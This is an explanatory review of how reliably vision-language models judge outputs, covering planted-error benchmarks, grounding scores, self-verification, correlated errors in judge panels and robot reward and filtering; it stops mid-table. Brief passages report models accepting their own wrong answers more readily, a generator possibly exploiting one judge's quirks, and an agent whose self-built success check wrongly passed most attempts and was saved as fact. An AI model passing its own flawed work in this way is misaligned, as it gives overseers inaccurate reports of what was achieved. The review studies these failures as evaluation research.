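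The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all at their highest available reasoning setting. With named axes, the judge gives a separate score or verdict on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. An ideal judge would have 0% in the error columns and 100% in the harmless columns.

| Changes that did not affect the score or verdict (%, range over four judges) | Text: errors | Text: harmless | Images: errors | Images: harmless |
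| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score | 32.3–44.1 | 43.1–50.0 | 46.2–54.8 | 54.7–68.3 |
| Single score, named axes | 24.6–33.3 | 26.3–42.5 | 33.0–46.5 | 43.0–60.2 |
| Comparison | 13.1–22.8 | 12.8–18.3 | 31.5–36.1 | 20.3–35.1 |
| Comparison, named axes | 11.6–15.7 | 12.3–22.2 | 17.7–25.9 | 11.4–19.0 |
| Score against a reference | 15.1–21.8 | 17.3–26.1 | 21.7–30.0 | 30.4–35.9 |

When the judges gave a plain single score, roughly a third to a half of the errors did not change it. The judges may miss even more than this, because the measure counts any change in the score as a detection, including a rise. A judge that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would repeat its score one time in five, so it would appear to miss only 20% of errors.

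Harmless changes moved GPT-5.4's plain score almost as often as errors in text did (52.2% of the time, compared with 55.9%). Naming axes raised both rates to about 72%, so much of its apparent gain in single scoring seems to come from scores moving more often after any change, harmless or not. These rates leave out the direction of the move, so the scores may still have fallen more often after errors.

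Comparison is a stricter test, because a judge that guessed would miss about half the errors. With named axes, the judges missed only 12% to 16% of the errors in text and 18% to 26% of those in images. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend this format, but the judges usually preferred one output even when the difference was harmless and the right verdict was a tie. With named axes, all four judges reacted to harmless changes in images more often than to errors. A comparison between two nearly equal image generators could therefore produce a clear winner because of harmless differences.

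This also casts some doubt on the low error rates for comparison. The altered images are edited copies of the originals, and editing can leave slight traces. A judge that tends to prefer the unedited image would choose correctly in many pairs without noticing the planted error.

Reference scoring came between the other two formats. In the main test, the altered output differed from the reference only in the planted change. When Khan and colleagues used a different correct image as the reference, Gemini's miss rate for images fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. When they used a reworded text as the reference, both models missed slightly more errors.

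### The hardest errors, and the effect of more reasoning

In text, the judges had most trouble with errors in plainly visible details, such as a dalmatian described as a labrador, and with mistakes of context, such as a kimono described as a sari. They did much better on both when they compared texts instead of scoring them one at a time. In generated images, the hardest errors were violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow that points towards the light, whether the judges compared images or scored them singly. The easiest were faults that affect the whole scene, such as a room with a blank background. When the judges had a reference image, they had particular trouble with faulty lettering and labels.

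Khan and colleagues also ran the judges at low, medium and high reasoning settings. This is a better test than FailBench's comparison of long and short reasoning because the items stay the same. In single scoring, more reasoning helped with text, but the medium setting worked best for images. In comparisons, more reasoning generally made the judges worse. The team couldn't explain why because they couldn't inspect the reasoning. The main results used the highest setting, so some of these judges might do better with less reasoning.

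Judges sometimes mentioned an error in their written explanation but didn't lower the score. Khan and colleagues had another model look for such cases in the Gemini judge's explanations. Counting them as detections reduced the miss rate only slightly, so most missed errors didn't appear in the explanations either.

### Did the test favour Gemini?

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original texts, their altered versions and the editing instructions for the images, which Gemini 3 Pro Image drew and edited. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best judge in comparisons. With named axes, it missed 11.6% of the errors in text, while the other judges missed 13.7% to 15.7%. In images, it missed 17.7%, while the others missed 23.6% to 25.9%.

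The design could have helped Gemini in two ways. Gemini wrote the original text freely but had to get a detail wrong on purpose in the altered one, so a judge that favours its own usual wording would tend to pick the original. The original also reflects Gemini's own reading of the photograph. People reviewed these texts, but where a detail is open to dispute, Gemini is likely to interpret it the same way it did when writing.

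Gemini may simply be the better judge. Its lead in text is only two to four points, and the other models also found most errors in comparisons. To find out how much the design contributed, someone would have to repeat the test with originals and errors made by another company's models.

### Seeing the detail but following the answer

A model judging image descriptions can accept a wrong one because it misreads the photograph, for example by missing chocolate sprinkles. It can also read the photograph correctly but accept the wrong description because it is well written. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls both failures perceptual judgment bias.

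To separate errors in perception from errors in grading, the team gave judges a correct answer and a copy in which only the visual details were wrong. If a judge didn't rate the correct answer higher, the team asked it a direct question about the image. A wrong reply suggests that the judge misperceived the image, while a correct one suggests that it could perceive the detail but didn't use it when grading.

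| Judge | Also wrong when asked directly (%) | Right when asked directly (%) | All errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after Park and colleagues' training | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

For all three judges, more than half of the errors were of the second kind. These errors resemble those of the VLMs that recognised an actor and had his date of birth stored but didn't connect the two. However, a direct question such as "What colour is the car?" also directs the model to the relevant detail. Some of these judges may not have identified the colour at all while grading, rather than identified it and failed to use it. A model can also answer the direct question correctly by chance.

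Park and colleagues found more evidence that the judges relied on the text. When an answer contained both faulty reasoning and wrong visual details, the untrained judges preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time. A judge can reject such an answer for its reasoning without looking at the picture. When only the visual details were wrong, the untrained judges' accuracy fell by over 10%.

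The team then trained judges on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with wrong visual details, and one with both wrong details and faulty reasoning. The judge had to rank them in that order. It received a reward of 1 for the right order, 0 for the reverse order, and one third or two thirds for the orders in between. This training reduced Flex-Judge's error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%, and both kinds of error became less common.

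The trained judge's scores also agreed better with human scores on a wider benchmark, but the planted visual errors account for only part of this gain. In a separate experiment, the correlation with human scores was 0.404 before training, 0.454 after training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.476 with the full method. The drop in perceptual errors may not extend to other kinds of error, because the test used the same kind of alteration as the training and the judge may partly have learned how planted errors tend to look. All the judges in the experiment were small models with 7 billion parameters.

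### What a low grounding score means

Other researchers test whether a judge uses an image by changing the image instead of the text. Suppose a chart has a bar that reaches 40, and an answer gives its height as 60. The judge should reject the answer. The researchers then redraw the bar at 60 and leave the answer alone, so that the judge should now accept it. They also make a harmless change, such as saving the image again in a slightly different form, which shouldn't affect the verdict. The grounding score is

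G = P(verdict changes after redrawing) − P(verdict changes after a harmless edit).

A judge that never uses the image gets a grounding score of zero. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that a judge can also score zero if it reads the original chart correctly but fails to detect that the bar has changed. The edit doesn't alter the reading on which that judge's verdict depends, so the score can't distinguish it from a judge that ignores the image.

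Khanbayov and Kurban therefore require a second measurement, D, on the unedited image. The judge grades a correct answer and one with a planted visual error, and D is the share of cases in which it grades the correct one higher. If the wording doesn't reveal which answer is correct, a judge that ignores the image can't exceed 50%, so a higher rate is evidence that the judge uses the image.

The two measurements together also show how much is lost on the edited image:

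accuracy on original − accuracy on edited image = D − G − P(verdict changes after a harmless edit).

For example, suppose a judge prefers the correct answer in 80% of cases. Its verdict changes after 50% of the real edits and 4% of the harmless ones, so its grounding score is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. The loss is 0.80 − 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.30, which means the judge reads the original image correctly 80% of the time but the edited image only 50% of the time. The formula assumes that the verdict depends on the image only through whether the judge's reading matches the answer, which would not hold for a judge that weighs several visual cues.

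Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of questions, giving 36 combinations. In six, the grounding score was below 0.20 although the judge detected more than half of the planted errors. Someone who relied on the grounding score alone might have discarded those judges for ignoring the image. Khanbayov and Kurban call these six combinations "certified false alarms", but they give no margins of error for the detection rates, so a rate just above 50% could be due to chance.

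The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision on science questions, where it detected every planted error but had a grounding score of zero. That result is based on only 22 questions. A further check found that, on this set, the judges' scores could change without switching the verdict between acceptance and rejection. Llama's scores may therefore have changed in response to some of the edits, in which case the low grounding score would still be misleading, but for a different reason.

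On the two larger sets of questions, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of the edits to details that it could read in the original, so the results don't show that the judges are reliable. The newest model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did best, with an average grounding score of 0.70 and a detection rate of 87%.

Neither measurement predicted how well a judge would choose among several candidate answers about charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest average grounding score, 0.20, but picked a visually wrong answer 11% of the time, less often than any other judge in that test. VisualPRM-8B had the second-highest grounding score, 0.57, and picked one 42% of the time. With so few judges, the test could have missed a weak relation.

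The objection doesn't apply to Park and colleagues' results, because they changed the answers, not the images. Their test is close to the second measurement that Khanbayov and Kurban ask for.

### Judges of image generators

A judge that works well when a benchmark is released can become less accurate as image generators change. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened to GenEval, a popular test of whether generated images match simple prompts. GenEval's judge combines an object detector with an older model that matches images to words, and doesn't use a VLM. The team collected more than 23,000 human ratings of images from eight generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was released before the benchmark, GenEval's score was 44.8% and the human score was 42.5%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%.

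The error also put Gemini 2.5 Flash Image behind Qwen-Image and Bagel in GenEval's ranking, while people placed it ahead of both. Most of GenEval's mistakes on recent generators must have been rejections of correct images. For example, GenEval checks positions by drawing boxes around objects, and a correct picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten parts each. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five parts: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. A VLM answers one question about each part, and a method called Soft-TIFA combines the answers into a score. According to human ratings, the best generators got 85.3% of the parts right, but no generator got more than 35.8% of the prompts completely right.

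Soft-TIFA grades an image by asking simple questions about parts of the prompt. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, it gave a correct image a higher score than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% when the same model answered a single question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues argue that grading by parts will also remain more reliable as image generators improve, because simple questions depend less on what the image as a whole looks like.

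The same Qwen model did much worse on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), where it had to choose which of two generated images people preferred. Its accuracy was 59.4%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, scored 60.3%, GPT-5 scored 70.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro was best with 74.4%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

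GenEval 2 tests whether an image contains the listed parts, and its prompts follow fixed templates. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* uses more varied prompts, and a preference can depend on composition or lettering as well as on accuracy. It also contains harder pairs, because Hu and colleagues ran nine judges on every pair and removed the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed.

That selection affects the comparison with people, who agreed with one another on 95.3% of the image pairs. The team had also dropped pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference, keeping only about half. Removing pairs that are easy for models and pairs that are hard for people makes the gap between models and people larger than it would be on a random sample. The selection may also have favoured Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5, because GPT-5 was one of the nine judges and Gemini 3 Pro wasn't. The removed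 pairs therefore probably included many that GPT-5 would have got right. The result still supports the view that Gemini models are good judges, since the images came from several companies' generators, but it is weak evidence of the size of their lead.

The judges agreed with people up to 12 percentage points less often when both outputs came from the same generator. Such pairs usually differ in smaller ways, and a developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several images from one generator relies on these comparisons. On a separate task, in which models solved visual problems, the judges favoured answers that included pictures. They agreed with people 28 to 49 percentage points more often when people preferred an answer with a picture than when people preferred one with only text.

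Some developers now use a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image generators, reports GenEval 2 scores from both the official Qwen judge and InternVL3.5-38B, which answer the same questions about the same images. If a generator improves under both judges, it is less likely to have merely exploited one judge's quirks, but the second judge doesn't help if both misread the same images.

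## Does a model that checks another make the same visual mistakes?

A second model reduces errors only if it catches what the first one got wrong. The share of wrong answers that get through is

undetected errors = P(generator wrong) × P(judge accepts, given that the generator is wrong),

where the generator is the model whose answer the judge checks. If an agent misreads 10% of checkboxes and the judge approves a fifth of those misreadings, 2% of all readings are wrong and approved.

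A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the second factor, because the two models may have correlated errors, meaning that they err on the same items more often than chance would produce. If the generator errs at rate *a*, the judge errs at rate *b*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then both err with probability

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

When both error rates are 10%, this gives a 1% chance that both models err for *r* = 0 and 5.5% for *r* = 0.5. The judge is right 90% of the time in both cases, but it misses 10% of the generator's errors when *r* = 0 and 55% when *r* = 0.5. The correlated judge also rejects fewer correct answers (5% instead of 10%), so it would look better in a test that counted only false alarms.

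### A model judging its own answers

Errors in answering and checking should be most strongly correlated when a model checks its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-checking with an audit called VeriMap, using six small open VLMs and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct.

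On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The published balanced accuracies average about 55%, which implies that the models also accepted about 81% of their correct answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right. In a later experiment on the same datasets, 41% of the models' first answers were correct. At these rates, about 42% of all answers would be wrong but accepted.

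A model may accept its own wrong answers because it is lenient with every model's answers. To find out whether models are especially lenient with their own, the team had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgments. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easily each generator's errors passed, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a judge that would accept another model's error 60% of the time would accept the same kind of error from itself 78% to 93% of the time.

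Models might favour their own answers because of the wording. In a follow-up with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, they also favoured their own correct answers. The preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but much of that difference came from Gemma-4-E4B, and the other five models averaged about 3 points. MedGemma-1.5-4B, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its right and wrong answers about equally.

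This doesn't make self-checking any safer. A judge that solves the question again and compares the results will tend to accept its own answers, right or wrong, even if it has no preference for its own style. The follow-up can't separate this effect from a preference for familiar wording.

### Why a second look adds little

Jin and colleagues point out that checking an answer about an image is often no easier than finding it. A model that has to check whether a scan shows three nodules must count the nodules again. By contrast, solving an equation can take many steps, but checking a solution only takes substituting it back in.

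A model that checks its own answer in a new conversation no longer sees that answer, but it starts from the same visual tokens and has no new evidence about the picture. Details that the encoder lost are still missing, and the language model may again overlook details it tends to miss.

The team tested this by hiding the wrong answers and asking the questions again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Under a stricter scoring of 1,503 cases, 75.7% of the new answers repeated the error, 16.0% were wrong in another way or unresolved, and 8.3% were correct. Some repetition is expected because a model that always picks its most likely next word has little chance to answer differently, but it makes a second call to the same model less useful as a check.

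Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Encoded but Unused*. They traced visual evidence about objects and their colours, materials and shapes through the layers of two small VLMs. They estimate that in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, the model had encoded the evidence it needed but did not use it. If that holds more widely, a clearer picture would often not help a judge, but a more specific question might.

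Jin and colleagues have some evidence for this too. Cropping images to the region that annotators had marked as relevant lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 14 points, but it also lowered acceptance of correct answers by 24. The test used only 42 images, so the difference could be chance. In another small test, the judge had to check whether a marked area lay in, say, the left or right half of an image. Telling it the area's horizontal position raised the share of attempts that ended in a correct verdict from 48% to 57%, while telling it the vertical position didn't help. That is a clear gain, but the horizontal position gives the answer, so a competent judge would have scored close to 100%.

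Repeated checking can also preserve an error. For five rounds, the team sent each verdict and its explanation back to the model and asked for another answer. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The team asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict was, which may have led the models to replace some correct answers.

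### Turning a disagreement into a test

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, gives the judge a narrower question than "Is this answer correct?" It re-examines only answers that the model has already accepted. Each step is a separate call to the same model:

1. **Contrast:** the model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image, without looking at the image.
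2. **Measure:** the model receives only the image and this new question, and writes down what it observes.
3. **Bind:** the model receives the written observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

Suppose an agent reports that the box for "send me a paper copy" is empty, but a second reading finds it ticked. The new question might be whether there is a mark inside the box. The model that looks for the mark isn't told that the box was called empty, so the earlier answer can't influence it. If it writes "a small diagonal mark", the last step picks "ticked" and withdraws the approval.

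MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from about 71% to 40% or 45% and raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 60% or 61%. There are two figures for each because the paper's results by dataset and by model give different averages. The same discrepancy affects the comparison with the strongest earlier method, in which the model describes the evidence before it sees the answer. The paper reports that MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 points lower, but averages elsewhere in the paper differ by 19.4 points. MirageCheck does more than make the judge stricter, because when the team withdrew the same number of approvals at random on one dataset, balanced accuracy fell slightly.

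The size of the drop is a little puzzling. If a second answer repeats the original error about three quarters of the time, only about a quarter of the errors should produce a disagreement to test. But MirageCheck withdrew well over a third of the false acceptances. Either its second answers differed more often than in the earlier test, or it withdrew some approvals without a real disagreement.

MirageCheck also rejects many correct answers. On the PMC-VQA dataset, false acceptances fell from 72.5% to 40.3% of wrong answers, while false rejections rose from 14.8% to 31.4% of correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the generator is wrong. If 900 of its 1,000 answers were correct, MirageCheck would catch about 32 more errors at these rates but reject about 149 more correct answers. The additional errors caught outnumber the additional correct answers rejected only if at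 least a third of the answers are wrong. That was true of these models on medical questions, but it wouldn't be true of an agent that reads most screens correctly. A developer might still accept the additional rejections where a wrong approval would do far more harm than an unnecessary rejection, such as before a payment.

MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. In the cases where all the methods compared gave a verdict, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary checks by the same model accepted 76%. But the nine checks ran at a setting that removes most randomness, so they were nearly the same check repeated nine times.

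In the five-round experiment, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, which stopped the decline but hardly improved on the starting accuracy.

### From medical images to ordinary ones

The 71% is a poor estimate of how often a judge would approve a misread screenshot. When Jin and colleagues compared samples of medical and general images, all five models tested accepted wrong answers less often on the general ones, by 22 to 34 points. Medical questions also require specialist knowledge, and a model that hasn't learned what a disease looks like can't check a diagnosis, even if it reads the image accurately. The six models in the study are much weaker than the ones companies now use as judges, and the study provides no direct evidence about those.

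The argument about a second look should generalise better than the numbers, because it doesn't depend on the subject of the image or the size of the model. It's still unclear how much this matters in a frontier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on FOCUS, but the errors there were planted, so the results don't show how well it catches its own misreadings.

### Does a different model help?

A judge from another company has a different encoder and different training, so it should miss different things. FailBench makes it possible to check this because its 13 models judged the same robot recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' errors by dividing the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The overlap is 1 if the models make the same errors and 0 if they have no errors in common.

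Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, the two best models, had an overlap of 0.27. Each was wrong about a quarter of the time, and independent judges with that error rate would have an overlap of

0.25² / (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25²) = 0.14.

An overlap of 0.27 at this error rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23. It also means that Gemma would misjudge about 43% of the attempts that Gemini misjudged, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. So Gemma would catch over half of Gemini's errors, which is useful, but it would miss many more than its overall accuracy suggests. (Both models come from Google, though the average overlap across all 78 pairs was about the same, at 0.28.)

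Both high and low overlap between two models' errors can be misleading. The highest overlap, 0.82, is between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which call almost every attempt a failure and are therefore wrong about the same successes. One of the lowest, 0.04, is between RoboFAC-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B, and the latter approved 23 of 30 failed attempts in one source. A judge that rejects nearly everything and one that approves too much rarely make the same errors, but combining them doesn't make a good judge. Hard recordings and wrong labels also create overlap between models with quite different visual perception.

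The team then let the three best models vote. The majority scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, at roughly three times the cost. On assembly, it scored only 0.55, below Gemini's 0.60 alone. Three independent judges with these models' error rates would have scored about 0.82, so correlated errors lowered the vote's score by roughly four points. All three models apparently misjudged the same 134 attempts, compared with about 40 if their errors had been independent. The gain from voting was also small because the third model was weaker than the other two.

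### Overlooking the same pictures

Different models may also fail on the same images because they ignore the same details. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested this by blurring the part of an image that a question asks about, such as the spoon in "Is there a spoon in the image?" The measure of sensitivity is

KL(answer probabilities with the original image ‖ answer probabilities with the blurred image),

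where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the blur changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

For six small and medium-sized open models on three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of the questions had a sensitivity below 0.05, which Zhang counts as insensitive. The models tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The rank correlation between two models' sensitivities averaged 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families, even though models from different families don't share an encoder.

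These correlations describe insensitivity to the blur, and an insensitive answer can still be right. A model may still recognise a blurred spoon, or correctly guess from the kitchen around it that a spoon is there. Cases in which several models are wrong, confident and unaffected by the blur are more relevant to whether one model can check another. Zhang found only 11 such cases shared by Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In some of them, all three models denied that a plainly visible object was present. A panel of these models would have unanimously approved each error, and their stated probabilities would not have revealed it.

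Eleven cases is a small number for benchmarks with hundreds of questions each. The true number may be higher, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave garbled replies to 333 of the 500 questions in one benchmark, and the accuracy figures leave those out. Still, the count suggests that these models rarely make the same visual mistake confidently. Zhang presents the cases as three models converging on one wrong answer, but on yes-or-no questions this agreement adds little to the fact that all three were wrong, because only one wrong answer is possible.

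The study also supports the idea that models often fail to use what they encode. On 83 images where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, a simple classifier using each model's own encoder could tell blurred from clean images 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This doesn't prove that the encoders held the correct answer, because detecting a blur is easier than identifying what it covers.

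### How many judges a panel is worth

Adding judges helps because their individual mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that they share don't. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. It equals the size of the panel when *r* = 0 and drops to one when *r* = 1. For values of *r* in between, it cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges are added. Three judges with a correlation of 0.23, the value implied for Gemini and Gemma, would be equivalent to about two independent judges.

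Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families on a text-only task. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not have raised that number above about 2.6.

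The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences more than shared mistakes, because people disagreed about many of the sentences and the models may have chosen a reading that a minority of people also chose.

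In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found much the same with pictures. On three benchmarks of questions about images, 17 VLMs from eight families were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong but the best single model was right. Combining each family's answers into one before the families voted raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 points. Over whole benchmarks, the best of Bugaud's methods gained at most 2.45 points.

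A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only about 2.6 judges, but the panel still did better than any of its members. It is risky, though, to treat the votes as separate evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models counted as 3.51 judges. An analysis that treated every vote as independent found a statistically significant result in 79% of samples of 100 comparisons, compared with 52% when it treated each comparison as a single observation.

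In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a developer who uses two judges gets the equivalent of 1.31 independent judges if they come from the same family and 1.49 if they come from different families.

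## What happens when a wrong verdict is used as a reward, a filter or a signal to proceed?

Even a panel of judges reaches some wrong verdicts, and the harm they do depends on how the developer uses them. If a verdict only goes into a table of results, a false acceptance inflates a score. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers test programs that act in the physical world, describes uses in which a wrong verdict does more harm. A verdict can determine which attempts a system learns from, determine whether it stops or moves on, or serve as the reward that training tries to increase.

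### Filtering training data

Developers often train a robot policy on its own successful attempts and let a judge pick them out. The share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f),

where *s* is the share of all attempts that succeed, *t* is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of failures it accepts.

A judge that accepts 80% of successes and 25% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.775, about the same as that of the best model on FailBench. If 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the judge accepts 240 successes and 175 failures, so 58% of the accepted attempts are successes. If only 100 succeed, it accepts 80 successes and 225 failures, and the share drops to 26%. The judge's balanced accuracy is the same in both cases, but the share drops because a weaker policy produces fewer successes and more failures.

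Even the second set has a larger share of successes than the unfiltered attempts. If a policy learned to reproduce the accepted mix of successes and failures exactly, its success rate would rise from 10% to 26% after one round of filtering and training, 53% after two and 78% after three. This assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but they can change as the policy improves.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such a change on a simulated arm that had to place a 4 cm cube in a tray. The policy was a scripted movement with adjustable settings. In a hover failure, the attempt ends with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray's floor. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, saw the final frame from a low camera in front of the tray. Its verdicts did not affect training, because the simulator decided which attempts counted as successes.

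| Result (%) | Untrained policy | Refitted on all its attempts | Refitted on true successes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8 | 66.7 | 97.0 |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1 | 41.4 | 50.0 |
| Attempts that ended in an accepted hover | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

The policy trained on successes produced far fewer undetected hovers, but the judge accepted half of the remaining hovers. More of these were below the tray's rim, which hides the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. An earlier test with this camera found no false acceptances because all its hovers were above the rim. Selecting successes doesn't fully explain the higher acceptance rate, since refitting the policy on all its attempts also raised it.

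A developer can also make the judge stricter. In one test that Li and colleagues cite, a VLM wrongly accepted 26.1% of failures. Better instructions reduced this to zero on the same clips, but the model then accepted only 68.8% of successes. It is often better for a filter to reject some successes than to accept failures, because a robot can usually make more attempts.

Some agents filter their own experience. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that write programs for robots and save code and notes for later tasks, and found that wrong beliefs saved this way carry over to those tasks. In one run, the agent built its own check for whether it had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 episodes. The check marked 699 later attempts as successes and was wrong on 91% of them. It also ended each of these attempts, and the agent saved its verdicts as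 facts. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The check may not have failed for visual reasons, but a VLM's misreading could spread through an agent's memory in the same way.

### Moving on to the next step

A robot doing a long task has to decide when each step is finished. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (June 2026), Hu, Shridhar and colleagues tested systems in which a VLM plans the task and gives short commands to a VLA. A success detector monitors the scene and returns control to the planner when the command is complete. To find out how accurate the detector has to be, they falsified its answers in simulation with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%.

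An error rate of 10% did no harm, and performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false acceptances did far more damage than false rejections. Hu and colleagues think a false acceptance makes the planner move on with the step unfinished. After a false rejection, the detector checks again and will probably get the next answer right.

Repeated checks widen this difference. Suppose the detector makes five checks before a step is finished and errs independently each time.

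| Error rate per check | Chance of at least one false acceptance before the step is finished | Average number of extra checks after it is finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 83% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.0 |

The planner sees the scene again whenever it regains control, so it can repeat an unfinished command. This may explain why a 10% error rate did no harm, despite the 41%. Interruptions also seem to do little harm. When a timer returned control to the planner every eight seconds, whether or not the step was finished, the system completed 52.4% of long tasks, compared with 57.4% when the detector's verdicts were left unaltered.

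Real errors may do more harm because they persist. If the arm blocks the camera's view of a bowl, the detector may miss the banana in it at every check, and the robot will keep working on a finished step. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem for false rejections. False acceptances can also persist if the planner misreads the scene in the same way as the detector. In the team's standard setup, the simulator gave the planner data on which objects were touching, which would have helped it detect a false report. A planner on a real robot would usually have to infer this from images.

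A separate visual check can still help. *FEIJOA* (2026) replayed 20 steps in which a Spot robot had failed to place an object or wipe a surface. With only a text status report, the agent marked 9 of the 20 as done and moved on. It did so 6 times when it also received images from before and after the step, and twice when it received a verdict from a model whose only task was to judge the outcome. The 20 steps apparently came from failures that this model had already flagged, so the test doesn't show how many failures the model misses.

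When false rejections make a robot start again, even a small share of them can outweigh the benefit of catching failures. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated how many are tolerable for a monitor that stops and resets a simulated robot when the robot seems to be failing. With OpenVLA-OFT, which failed 13.7% of its attempts, even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would be worse than no monitor if it interrupted more than about 3% of the successful attempts. An actual monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but on average only after 133 of 220 steps, which lowered the limit to about 1%. It interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts, so it was worse than no monitor.

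### Teaching a robot with a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a policy attempts a task many times, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A false acceptance can therefore teach the policy to repeat a failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, found several such errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. It scored each attempt from 1 to 5:

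- A gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt a 5.
- When the robot did open the drawer, the model gave it a 2.
- A robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. At the end it seemed to be still holding the monkey above the towel, and the model gave it a 5.

The team then asked the model to describe the videos, and it wrote that the gripper in the first had closed around the handle and dragged the box. Its description of the second ended before the drawer opened. The model identified the objects and the purpose of the movement correctly but got the outcome wrong.

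Lee and colleagues trained two judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the available recordings showed successes, so the team created examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes an example of failure if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. The team then used the larger judge, RoboReward 8B, to train a real robot arm.

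| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel (% success) | Open drawer (% success) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
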